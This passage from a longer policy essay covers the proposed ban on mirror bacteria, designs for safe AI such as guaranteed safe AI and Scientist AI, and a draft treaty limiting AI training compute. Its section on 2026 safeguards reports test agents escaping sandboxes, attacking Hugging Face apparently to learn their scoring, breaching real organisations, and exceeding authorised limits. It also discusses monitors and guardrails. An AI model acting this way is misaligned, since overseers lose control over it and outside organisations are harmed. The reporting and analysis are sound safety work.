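Bacteria regularly get into the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. Adamala and colleagues feared that mirror bacteria would evade the immune system and multiply until they killed the host. Because the bacteria would not need to adapt to a particular species, they might infect people, animals and plants. Outdoors, with few natural enemies, they might spread like an invasive species and keep causing new infections. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species.

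The paper describes a possible outcome but gives no probability for it. The biochemist Michael Kay, a co-author, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there was not enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk. The group thought the ability to make mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* later reported an estimate of ten to 30 years and about half a billion dollars.

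Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also recommended that governments not permit research with that goal and that funders not fund it. This is fine-grained relinquishment, and the group specified what it wanted to forbid, which Bill Joy never did. Like a moratorium, the proposed ban has a condition for ending, but nobody has promised to meet that condition by any date.

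### Why they rejected containment

Adamala and colleagues considered a safer design, a mirror bacterium that depends on an ingredient absent from nature, and judged it insufficient. This would be a stricter version of chi-1776, the weakened bacterium of the 1970s, which needed an ingredient that human tissue does not contain. The mirror bacterium might lose its dependence through evolution, or somebody might make a mistake. Several dependencies would reduce the chance of escape but not eliminate it, and even high-containment laboratories have accidents.

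Engineered dependence has improved since chi-1776. Biologists have grown *E. coli* engineered to need an artificial amino acid and saw none escape that need in 100 days, long enough for the bacteria to evolve. But a mirror bacterium would have to meet a far stricter standard than the one NIH accepted in 1976, which allowed about one cell in 100 million to preserve its foreign DNA. Suppose a single survivor from a spilled litre of dense culture, about a trillion cells, might start an irreversible invasion, and a laboratory wanted at most a one in 1,000 chance of leaving any. Then no more than one cell in 10^15 could survive, a standard ten million times stricter than NIH's. Three independent safeguards that each failed in one cell in 100,000 would meet it in theory, but observing even one cell in which all three failed would take about a thousand litres of the culture.

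Better engineering might eventually answer the objection about accidents, but not the group's second objection, that someone else could remove the safeguards from a contained mirror bacterium comparatively easily. Others could also copy the method and leave the safeguards out. The safe version would therefore give someone who didn't adopt the safeguards most of what they needed to make the dangerous one. Trevor Kletz's slogan about leaks applies to the knowledge of how to make mirror bacteria as well as to the bacteria themselves.

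NIH had good reasons to be more tolerant. An escaped *E. coli* carrying a foreign gene would still have faced competitors, viruses, antibiotics and immune systems that could recognize it. Biologists already had the host and could test it, but they would have to build a mirror bacterium to test one directly. Scientists also expected recombinant DNA to lead to discoveries they could not easily make in other ways. NIH still prohibited some experiments, such as those with smallpox DNA, and the 2024 proposal in effect adds mirror organisms to that category.

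Adamala and colleagues were also pessimistic about defences. Mirror-image antibiotics or resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could deploy them across entire ecosystems. Joy had rejected shields too, but Adamala's group explained which biological protections would fail and why.

### Useful molecules and a disputed line

Mirror-image molecules that cannot reproduce are already useful. Enzymes have trouble breaking them down, so drugs made from them can last longer in the body. The Straits Times gives the example of etelcalcetide, which is built almost entirely from right-handed amino acids and is given to dialysis patients. Adamala and colleagues want no new restrictions on this kind of work. They also want research to continue on synthetic cells of ordinary handedness, on how immune systems react to mirror molecules, and on ways to detect mirror bacteria.

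They recommended restrictions that apply before a finished organism exists, to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a set of mirror proteins sufficient for a cell. They also suggested monitoring purchases of certain mirror-image building blocks. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), some scientists prefer a different limit and would prohibit mirror ribosomes, the mirror versions of the machinery with which cells make proteins. However, mirror ribosomes might also make mirror-image drugs.

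Drawing the line early gives inspectors more time but restricts more useful chemistry. Drawing it at the living organism restricts almost nothing of value, but prevention has already failed by the time anyone crosses it. The Straits Times article, whose authors helped host a conference on the subject in Singapore, reports that scientists have not agreed on how far back to draw the line. It suggests increasing scrutiny in stages as research gets closer to a self-copying organism. That would be more flexible than a single line but easier to dispute, since each researcher could claim to be at an earlier stage.

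### Doubts about the danger

In January 2025 the British government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, invited specialists to discuss the warning. The notes of that meeting, *Mirror life* (Government Office for Science, 2025), describe the danger with less certainty than the *Science* paper does, although two of its authors attended. The mismatch that would hide a mirror bacterium from the immune system might also prevent it from causing disease in some of the usual ways, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger. Some existing antibiotics might cure an infection. The specialists also thought mirror organisms were at least decades away, if they were possible at all.

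A common reply is that a bacterium can kill its host without attacking it. The same notes acknowledge that even limited growth could be harmful, since the bacteria would take up space, oxygen and nutrients. WHO adds that only a few antibiotics would work, because most also have a handedness, and that treating every affected species would probably be impossible.

Another objection, from a reader commenting on the forum post *biological risk from the mirror world*, is that ordinary bacteria would outcompete mirror ones, which would have a much harder time reproducing. He added that some immune defences do not depend on handedness, and that natural bacteria already use some mirror-image amino acids in their cell walls but still die. These points are reasonable. Adamala and colleagues accept that mirror bacteria would be worse at acquiring some nutrients, but reply that having fewer enemies might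 compensate.

The outcome depends on whether mirror bacteria multiply faster than they die. Suppose the ordinary bacteria in a pond multiply at a rate of 1.0 a day, and viruses and predators kill them at the same rate. A mirror strain that grew half as fast but died only a quarter as fast would have a net growth rate of 0.25 a day and double about every three days. If competition for food cut its growth to a fifth of the ordinary rate, with the same death rate, it would die out. Nobody has measured these rates, so neither the proposal's supporters nor its critics can be confident about the result. The supporters have the better argument about what to do in the meantime, because if they are wrong, the world loses an organism with few known uses.

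Chemists who make mirror molecules have more to lose from a badly written rule. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes large mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in September 2025 that fear of a remote, hypothetical organism should not stop this research. He has an obvious interest in the question, but he also knows unusually well how hard the chemistry is. Adamala and colleagues largely agree with him about the value of the molecules, so the dispute is mostly about the few molecules that are both useful and a possible step toward an organism. The British notes give the example of a limit on the length of mirror DNA, which could block a complete genome while permitting short strands for drugs, but would also hinder people who want to store data in long strands.

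### From a recommendation to a funding rule

Scientists continued the discussion at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and in Singapore in September 2026. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which supports work on the risks, asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop on the science and on possible rules for the steps leading to a mirror bacterium. *Mirror Life*, published by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board in March 2026, called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to define red lines. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee asked for a precautionary global moratorium, but none of these bodies can force anyone to comply.

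The United States went further on 20 July, when it barred federal funding for experiments that make biological agents more dangerous. The *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026) lists the "creation of mirror organisms" among these experiments in its footnotes. An institution that breaks the rule can lose its current federal research funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years. Agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance and have until mid-January 2027 to write the policy into grants and contracts.

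The policy has large gaps. It does not prohibit privately funded work, and the government acknowledges that a ban would require further legislation. Universities and companies that receive federal money for biology must report dangerous projects paid for by others, but those that receive none are only encouraged to supervise themselves. Designing an organism purely on a computer is generally allowed. The policy does not name the genomes and protein sets that Adamala and colleagues wanted to restrict, and it mentions mirror organisms only in two footnotes. Eleven days later, *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) still said that governments had not articulated policy responses.

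By September 2026 no government had passed a law against creating mirror life, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the American policy. The Biological Weapons Convention bases its ban on purpose, so it forbids its members to make a mirror organism as a weapon but not out of curiosity. Apart from the American funding rule, a scientist who wanted to build one would face mainly the disapproval of colleagues.

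A breach would also be hard to notice. According to the British notes, current disease surveillance would miss mirror life because it recognizes only natural handedness. In October 2026 three researchers proposed a test that would use polarized light from fluorescent dyes to distinguish mirror cells from ordinary ones. News Maven's *Would you know how to distinguish a “mirror” cell* points out that the researchers have not shown it works on mirror organisms, which do not exist. Even a perfect test would probably reveal an escape too late to reverse it, so monitoring purchases, grants and publications is a better way to detect a breach.

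### Why so many scientists agreed

Scientists reached broad agreement on the organism itself within two years, partly because they had so little to give up. No company sells a mirror organism or has built factories to make one. The main commercial motive would be to produce mirror molecules cheaply, and Adamala and colleagues say that other methods can supply them. But according to the British notes, chemists cannot yet make some promising mirror molecules in quantity. Left-handed glucose once looked attractive as a calorie-free sweetener but never reached the market because it was too expensive to make. If chemical methods stay expensive, a company might eventually want to make such molecules with mirror organisms, and the ban would then restrict something people could sell.

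Few laboratories could attempt the work, and scientists close to it signed the warning, much as the inventors of recombinant DNA did in 1974. If each capable laboratory had a 0.1% chance of trying in any year, the chance that none would try for ten years would be about 90% with ten laboratories and less than 0.01% with a thousand. The UN board expects progress to reduce the cost and complexity of making mirror life, which is a good reason to agree on rules while few laboratories are capable of it.

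No armed forces are known to have shown interest either. Mirror life might infect the attacker's own people and crops, so as a weapon it would have the drawbacks that led Nixon's advisers to dismiss biological weapons, in a more extreme form. But some governments may disagree. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarizes a July 2026 report by RAND, an American research organization, which warns that somebody might pursue mirror life believing it would be a controllable weapon. RAND's researchers consider secrecy destabilizing, and also impractical because the materials and skills are spread around the world. They want the United States to start by working openly with China, since an agreement among American allies alone could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

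## Designs for safe AI

Scientists gave up little by agreeing not to make mirror bacteria, but AI researchers have wanted machines as intelligent as people since the 1950s. At first, those who worried most about such machines tried to make them safe rather than prevent them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made an early case for trying to make them safe but later changed his mind.

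### Who has to cooperate

In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", Yudkowsky (2008) sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs a majority, such as most of a country's voters, while a local strategy needs only one group with enough talent and money for a specific task. He wrote that raising $100 million is hard but "vastly easier" than bringing about a global political change.

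Yudkowsky thought that relinquishing a technology usually requires unanimity, which he considered impossible because someone would eventually develop it anyway. He raised the same objection to AIs designed never to grow beyond a fixed level. Such AIs would make no difference if they could neither defeat AIs without that limit nor stop people from building them.

A majoritarian strategy could work for AI only if a single defector could not cause a global catastrophe. Yudkowsky doubted that this condition would hold because he expected sharp jumps in machine intelligence. The first AI to pass some threshold, such as the ability to improve itself, might then determine everyone's future. That would make safe design a local problem, which one group would have to solve only once, but on the first try and before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard. He could not calculate how likely a sharp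 jump was, but he thought the technical work would still be useful if progress was gradual.

The plan relies on the first safe AI being able to stop later unsafe ones, so its builders would in effect police the world. The plan also gives every group that trusts its own design a reason to hurry.

### Why Yudkowsky now wants a halt

In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. He had earlier called this kind of agreement impossible. He expected that building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone.

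Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AI's abilities had advanced far ahead of anyone's understanding of how to control them, and that the missing research might take decades. He did not claim that safe superhuman AI was impossible in principle, but he thought nobody would survive a failed first attempt to learn from it. He also objected to how companies build AI, because nobody can read a trained network's aims from the billions of numbers inside it. He and Nate Soares of MIRI expanded the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and MIRI has drafted a treaty.

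This change of strategy makes sense even if a worldwide halt is no easier than it looked in 2008. Someone who gives safe design a 20% chance of success and a halt 5% should work on safe design. If they later lower their estimate for safe design to 1%, the halt becomes the better option, even though its chance is still 5%. The largest AI models also need thousands of advanced chips, so a halt would have to bind the owners of big data centres rather than every programmer.

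### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler (2019) objected that studies of superintelligence usually imagined a single mind pursuing a goal. He proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services instead. The forum LessWrong defines an AI service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Translating a contract fits this definition, but making as much money as possible does not.

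To build an AI service, researchers choose a problem, define the range of possible solutions, write down an objective and run an optimization method until it produces a system that does the task. AI could do each of these steps. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides by Drexler (2019), describes a process in which automated research improves AI, which further automates research, until services can perform any task people want, including developing new services. Together, the services would then have general intelligence, although no single program would need a lasting goal.

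Drexler called the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". As a description, it has been partly right. In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined a superhuman mind solving protein folding on its way to nanotechnology. By 2020 AlphaFold, a specialized program, was predicting the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments, without pursuing any wider goal. But language models did not develop as Drexler expected. A single model now translates, writes software and answers medical questions, and companies have turned such models into agents, systems that plan and act on their own. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that the technology had developed very differently from anything he had anticipated, though he thought his account of how AI is organized still fitted well.

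As a prescription, Drexler's model depends on customers continuing to want AI for bounded tasks. Someone who wants an AI to earn money without supervision has little use for a bounded service. People can also connect a planning service to services that write code and make purchases, and the combination may behave like the kind of agent Drexler hoped to avoid.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

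*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should prove that an AI is safe enough instead of relying on tests. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. The paper compares AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory eventually reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

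The approach has three parts, each of which can be weak or strong. A world model predicts what will happen if the AI takes a given action. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then uses the world model to check whether the proposed action meets the specification, and produces either a proof that it does or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

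| Part | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| Safety specification | The intuitions of human judges | A formal rule made of parts that people have audited |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

The AI that proposes the action can remain a black box, because the guarantee comes from checking the proof. Finding a proof may take a very capable AI, but a few hundred lines of ordinary code can check it. *AI and World Models* (2026) proposes a similar "Engineer AI", whose proofs non-AI software would check.

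A safety proof based on a world model is only as reliable as the model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculated that if the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a plan proven safe for *n* steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. With an *ε* of one in 10,000, this minimum is about 90% for 1,000 steps but 37% for 10,000. They therefore suggested approving a system for a limited time, then verifying it again or switching it to a safe mode. They also wanted monitors to watch for signs that the world model was wrong, and a simpler backup for systems that cannot safely stop, such as a moving car.

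### An AI that only estimates what is true

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of that paper and one of the founders of modern AI, has developed a design called Scientist AI. He launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build it, according to Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argued that today's training methods can give an AI goals that nobody chose. Language models first learn to imitate human writing, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward them for answers people approve of, which can encourage flattery or deception. A Scientist AI would learn to explain its data without trying to change the world.

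*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a design for safe AI. Software converts the training text into separate statements and records most of them as claims that somebody made at a certain time, rather than as facts. The main program, the Predictor, then learns to estimate the probability that any statement is true, given the evidence. Its training never rewards it for what happens in the world after it answers. A second program, the Explainer, can suggest hidden facts that would help answer a question, and the Predictor averages over them. Finally, ordinary code that people can inspect determines whether to release the answer.

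Bengio's team gave two reasons to expect no hidden goals. The 2025 paper argues that a theory of the world is less probable the longer it is, and that adding goals would make it longer. Ten extra bits of instructions would reduce a theory's initial probability by a factor of 1,024. The 2026 paper contains a proof that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause serious harm, the Predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns are rare among possible Predictors, and the training does not directly encourage them.

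Suppose a disaster required 40 particular wrong answers, each with an independent one in ten chance. The chance of all 40 would be 1 in 10^40. But if a single flaw in the training could cause all 40 errors, disaster would be about as likely as that flaw. The proof is therefore only as convincing as its assumptions about how training works, which nobody has yet tested on a full-scale system. Bengio and colleagues also specified what converting text into claims has to achieve, but did not supply a finished method for doing it.

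### A drug request, step by step

Suppose a chemist asks an AI to design a new antibiotic, and the AI proposes a molecule. In a guaranteed safe design, the specification might allow at most a 0.1% chance that the drug seriously poisons a patient. The world model might contain three theories of how the molecule acts in the body, with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. The verifier proves that the risk of poisoning is at most 0.01% under the first theory, 0.2% under the second and 20% under the third. The probability-weighted average of these limits is about 0.23%, so the verifier rejects the molecule. Almost all of that average comes from the least likely theory.

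The chemist then tests the molecule on liver cells, and it passes. The first two theories predicted this result, but the third gave it only a one in ten chance. The third theory's probability falls to about 0.1%, the upper limit on the risk falls to about 0.05%, and the verifier approves the molecule. The approval still depends on the three theories. Dalrymple and colleagues noted that even a perfect model of physics could not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

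With Scientist AI, the chemist would ask for the probability that the molecule damages the liver. If a manufacturer has called a similar compound safe, the training data record only that the manufacturer made that claim. The Explainer generates a relevant question, such as whether the molecule blocks a certain liver enzyme. The Predictor estimates a 10% chance that it does, and a 31% chance of liver damage if it does and 1% if it does not. The overall risk is 0.10 × 31% + 0.90 × 1%, or 4%. The chemist can also use the calculation to decide what to test next, since finding that the molecule does not block the enzyme would reduce the estimate to 1%.

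A Scientist AI can also serve as a guardrail that checks another AI's actions before they take effect. Suppose an agent wants to send the molecule's recipe to a customer under a rule against harming people. In the 2025 version, the guardrail first lists the plausible meanings of the rule, which might protect only patients or anyone exposed to the molecule. It then estimates the probability that sending the recipe would violate at least one of these meanings, and blocks the action if that probability is above a set limit. If the risk is 0.5% for patients but 3% for everyone exposed, a guardrail with a 1% limit blocks the recipe, even though the risk for patients alone is below the limit.

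The 2026 version compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it doesn't. An answer that raises the risk from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, and so does one that raises it from one in a million to two in a million. A limit on this ratio strict enough to guard against common accidents could therefore also block answers that raise the risk by only one in a million.

Without the guardrail, an accurate predictor of toxicity would also help a poisoner. In 2022 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that, in a test of possible misuse, their drug-design software had proposed 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in less than six hours.

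### What exists so far

Nobody has built a complete Scientist AI. LawZero started with about $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the design's core components. LawZero has also published an experiment in which existing language models could often detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. The result is relevant to whether an AI can notice that it is in training, but the experiment did not test Scientist AI.

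Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme on guaranteed safety. The approach has narrow precedents. Engineers have long written safety specifications for aircraft and robot controllers, and Dalrymple and colleagues cited programs that translate simple software from one language to another and prove that the result does the same thing. No general-purpose AI has a comparable guarantee. One reason, according to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), is that it is hard to prove anything about neural networks. Most attempts at safety by design therefore avoid them or depart considerably from the way companies train their best models.

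Researchers increasingly present Scientist AI as one of several layers of protection. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is about to install a software patch. The Predictor would forecast the consequences, and other safeguards would cover the rest of the system.

### The safeguards in use in 2026

AI companies currently rely on other protections. They train models to refuse harmful requests, use separate programs to screen questions and answers, and test agents in environments that are supposed to be sealed. Several of these environments failed in 2026.

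From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI did not discover its own agents' likely role until 20 July, according to OpenAI's technical report.

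Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported, and OpenAI paused much of its work with its most capable models.

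In Kletz's terms, the sealed environments were protective equipment around a hazard that remained. The Hugging Face attack also fits Bengio's account of the danger, since the agents apparently sought information about their score in a way nobody had asked for. But the attack is not evidence that his alternative would work.

Other results suggest that safety depends heavily on safeguards staying switched on. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without the company's cyber screening. The Next Web reported in September that, in a simulation, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and customers do not get the unscreened version. In its June 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic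 judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups that wanted to do harm. It also judged that the model had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

According to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits.

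### Can anyone specify safety in an open world?

A guaranteed safe AI needs a definition of harm, which Dalrymple and colleagues admitted is hard to write outside narrow tasks. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on almost any fact about the person receiving it. Developers could use something easier to measure instead, but a capable AI may find actions that score well and still cause harm.

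Dalrymple and colleagues replied that other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do, and that better AI could help people write and criticize specifications. This is true, but writing a specification is still difficult. They also argued that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is weaker, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out harm from every plan it approves. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that people cannot inspect, and Dalrymple and colleagues accepted that a model of human behaviour might have to be less accurate to remain understandable.

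Their case is much stronger for limited systems. They proposed DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably stop working after a set time or outside a set area. The specifications for these devices are short, and they could help enforce a ban as well as replace one.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

Bengio's team described how someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its answers and new observations back into its next question, which would let it keep track of its situation and act over time. The 2026 paper acknowledges that people may use the Predictor as part of an agent. Its guarantee covers only goals that arise inside the Predictor. It does not cover deliberate misuse or errors caused by too little data or computing power.

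A predictor can also influence events without being turned into an agent. A forecast that a candidate will win may change how people vote, and several different forecasts might each come true if published. Bengio and colleagues propose asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer, and using a second copy to judge whether publishing the answer would be harmful. This is a sensible precaution for a developer who wants a safe predictor, but it does little to stop a developer who wants an agent from using the predictor to build one.

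### Agents earn more

Bengio acknowledges that most leading companies still favour autonomous agents because they expect immediate profits and lower costs, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). Customers who want work done will usually pay more for a system that does it than for one that estimates the probability of success. Chemical companies were slow to adopt Kletz's compact distillation device even though it was cheaper, and adopting a Scientist AI would require AI companies to give up their main product.

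Using Scientist AI as a guardrail partly answers this objection, because companies could keep their agents and add the check. But Bengio told The Guardian, in remarks reprinted by TRT World, that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. Somebody would have to train it on the scale of the leading commercial models, and LawZero hopes to persuade donors, governments or the companies to pay. Guaranteed safe AI makes more economic sense, at least in the long run. A company has to repeat its safety tests for every new model, whereas a good specification and a method of checking models against it could be reused at little extra cost.

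### Builders who ignore the safe design

Even a cheap, proven design would protect people only from the AIs that used it. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that solving the technical problem is not enough if the solutions "are not globally implemented". If Yudkowsky is right about sharp jumps in intelligence, a single unsafe AI could overwhelm everyone else, including careful builders. If progress is gradual, careful builders will have time to detect unsafe systems and defend against them, so it matters less if a single builder doesn't use the safe design.

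Designers have usually answered that safe AIs could defend against dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that humanity might need a safe superintelligent agent for this, because hostile groups could turn a harmless AI into a dangerous one and treaties can only reduce that risk. They proposed using Scientist AI to find out whether such an agent is possible. Like Drexler's shield against dangerous nanotechnology, this plan works only if the defenders finish first, and it relies on a defence that is itself a superintelligent agent.

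In a late 2026 interview, CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio said he wanted companies, governments and AI employees to stop developing ever more capable systems while LawZero works on a safer kind. The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA also allowed time for safer design, but it involved a small number of academic laboratories and lasted less than a year. Bengio is asking for a pause from an industry whose leading companies are competing to sell agents.

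## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence, and whether it could be enforced

A voluntary pause among AI companies would probably last only until one of them suspected a competitor of cheating. In November 2025 four researchers at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty that would bind governments instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains fifteen articles and lists arms control precedents for them. The researchers concede that bans are usually a poor way to deal with dangerous technologies, and that the political will for this one does not yet exist. They propose it anyway because they think superintelligence could kill everyone, and that even a 10% chance of that would justify a halt, for decades if necessary.

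### What the draft would forbid

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so its rules limit training compute. Developers could train a model with up to 10^22 operations without approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing and check that it used only methods on an approved list. Above 10^24, training would be illegal. A separate limit of 10^23 would apply to further training of existing models.

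Some developers already use more computation to train models than the upper limit allows. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24. People could keep using those models, many of which have been released for public download and can't be withdrawn. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the limits are cautious because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

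Anyone who broke the limits without permission would count as trying to build superintelligence, whatever they said they were doing. So inspectors would not have to prove intent, unlike under the Biological Weapons Convention.

The draft measures hardware in H100-equivalents, after a widely used NVIDIA chip. Anyone with more than 16 would have 120 days to put them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing AI.

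The treaty would also restrict research on better general-purpose training methods, on training across unmonitored sites and on better AI chips. Work on specialized AI, such as programs for medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue.

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, each with a veto, and the council could add members. Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or the equipment for making them. If one of these countries tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage the project, and as a last resort attack it.

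### What a partial halt would buy

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but others continued, another developer would catch up, probably in a couple of years. In these estimates, catching up means reaching the point where the leaders stopped, and nobody knows how much further it is from there to superintelligence.

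A two-year pause could be enough to finish a safety technique that was nearly ready. The authors think that making superintelligence safe may take much longer, though they accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. They therefore want the two governments to get other countries to join by offering security and access to AI chips, and by putting economic pressure on those that refuse. The Montreal Protocol similarly used trade restrictions to press countries to join. Its members could switch to other refrigerants, but a government that wants superintelligence for military power would have to settle for the AI it already has.

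Scher and colleagues concede several drawbacks. The world would give up some useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, and inspectors might leak secrets. Industry and financial markets would lose money, and some governments might misuse their new powers. They don't quantify any of these drawbacks. Like Joy, they rely on the premise that extinction is so bad that avoiding it justifies almost any sacrifice.

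### How long sixteen chips would take

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that capacity. Sixteen of them would therefore perform

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second.

At that rate, 10^22 operations take about 18 days and 10^24 take about five years. Scher and colleagues estimate shorter times, about a week and two years, because they assume that the owner uses less precise arithmetic, which roughly doubles the chip's speed, and gets 50% use out of the chip.

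On either calculation, someone with an unmonitored cluster could quickly finish a training run that the treaty requires them to report, but a banned run would take them a long time. Two years is still short for a treaty that might have to last for decades. The limit protects people mainly because a model trained with 10^24 operations isn't dangerous today.

The limit looks extremely strict. Outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 at about 5 × 10^26 operations, which by the same arithmetic would take sixteen chips some 2,500 years. The limit would become much less strict if developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing.

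### Why limiting chips is not enough

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given ability, though researchers disagree about how fast the requirement is falling. The standard estimate, which covers 2012 to 2023, is threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a December paper from the research organization Epoch AI, gives a central estimate of sixfold and a range from one (no progress) to 50. In the same month, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) analysed models from 2023 to 2025 and got 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how the author averaged the data. He expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% range of two to 200.

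These gains compound. The table shows what three years of them would do to a treaty that limited only chips and training compute.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain after three years | Compute needed today to match a 10^24 run made then | Time 16 chips would then need to match the largest runs of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10^24 | 2,500 years |
| 3-fold | 27 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 92 years |
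| 6-fold | 216 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 11 years |
| 16-fold | about 4,100 | 4.1 × 10^27 | 7 months |

At the highest of these rates, a legal training run would produce a better model than any of the giant runs of 2025, and a small unmonitored cluster could match those runs in months. Governments could keep lowering the limits to compensate, but even at the threefold rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below one chip within three years to stay equally strict. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider wrong in any case.

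They give two more reasons for restricting research. Progress sometimes comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced a 7.2-fold saving by itself. Somebody might also invent a kind of AI that needs far fewer chips, and the treaty's inspectors, who monitor chips, could miss it.

The figures in the table may be too high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of only two- to sixfold a year. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* thought 16- to 26-fold was reasonable as a measure of the falling cost of good test scores, but that it overstated progress in algorithms. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, changing some statistical assumptions could move the estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

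Gains from better algorithms also seem to depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an estimated 22,000-fold gain over a decade with a gain of perhaps 20-fold for training runs of about 10^16 operations. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the largest advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and test. If so, a limit on chips would slow research as well as training.

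The draft treaty's limit on unmonitored chips would probably not stop research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations in two leading models. That is less than half of what the draft would let anyone own without monitoring. The draft is therefore right that a long halt would have to cover research too.

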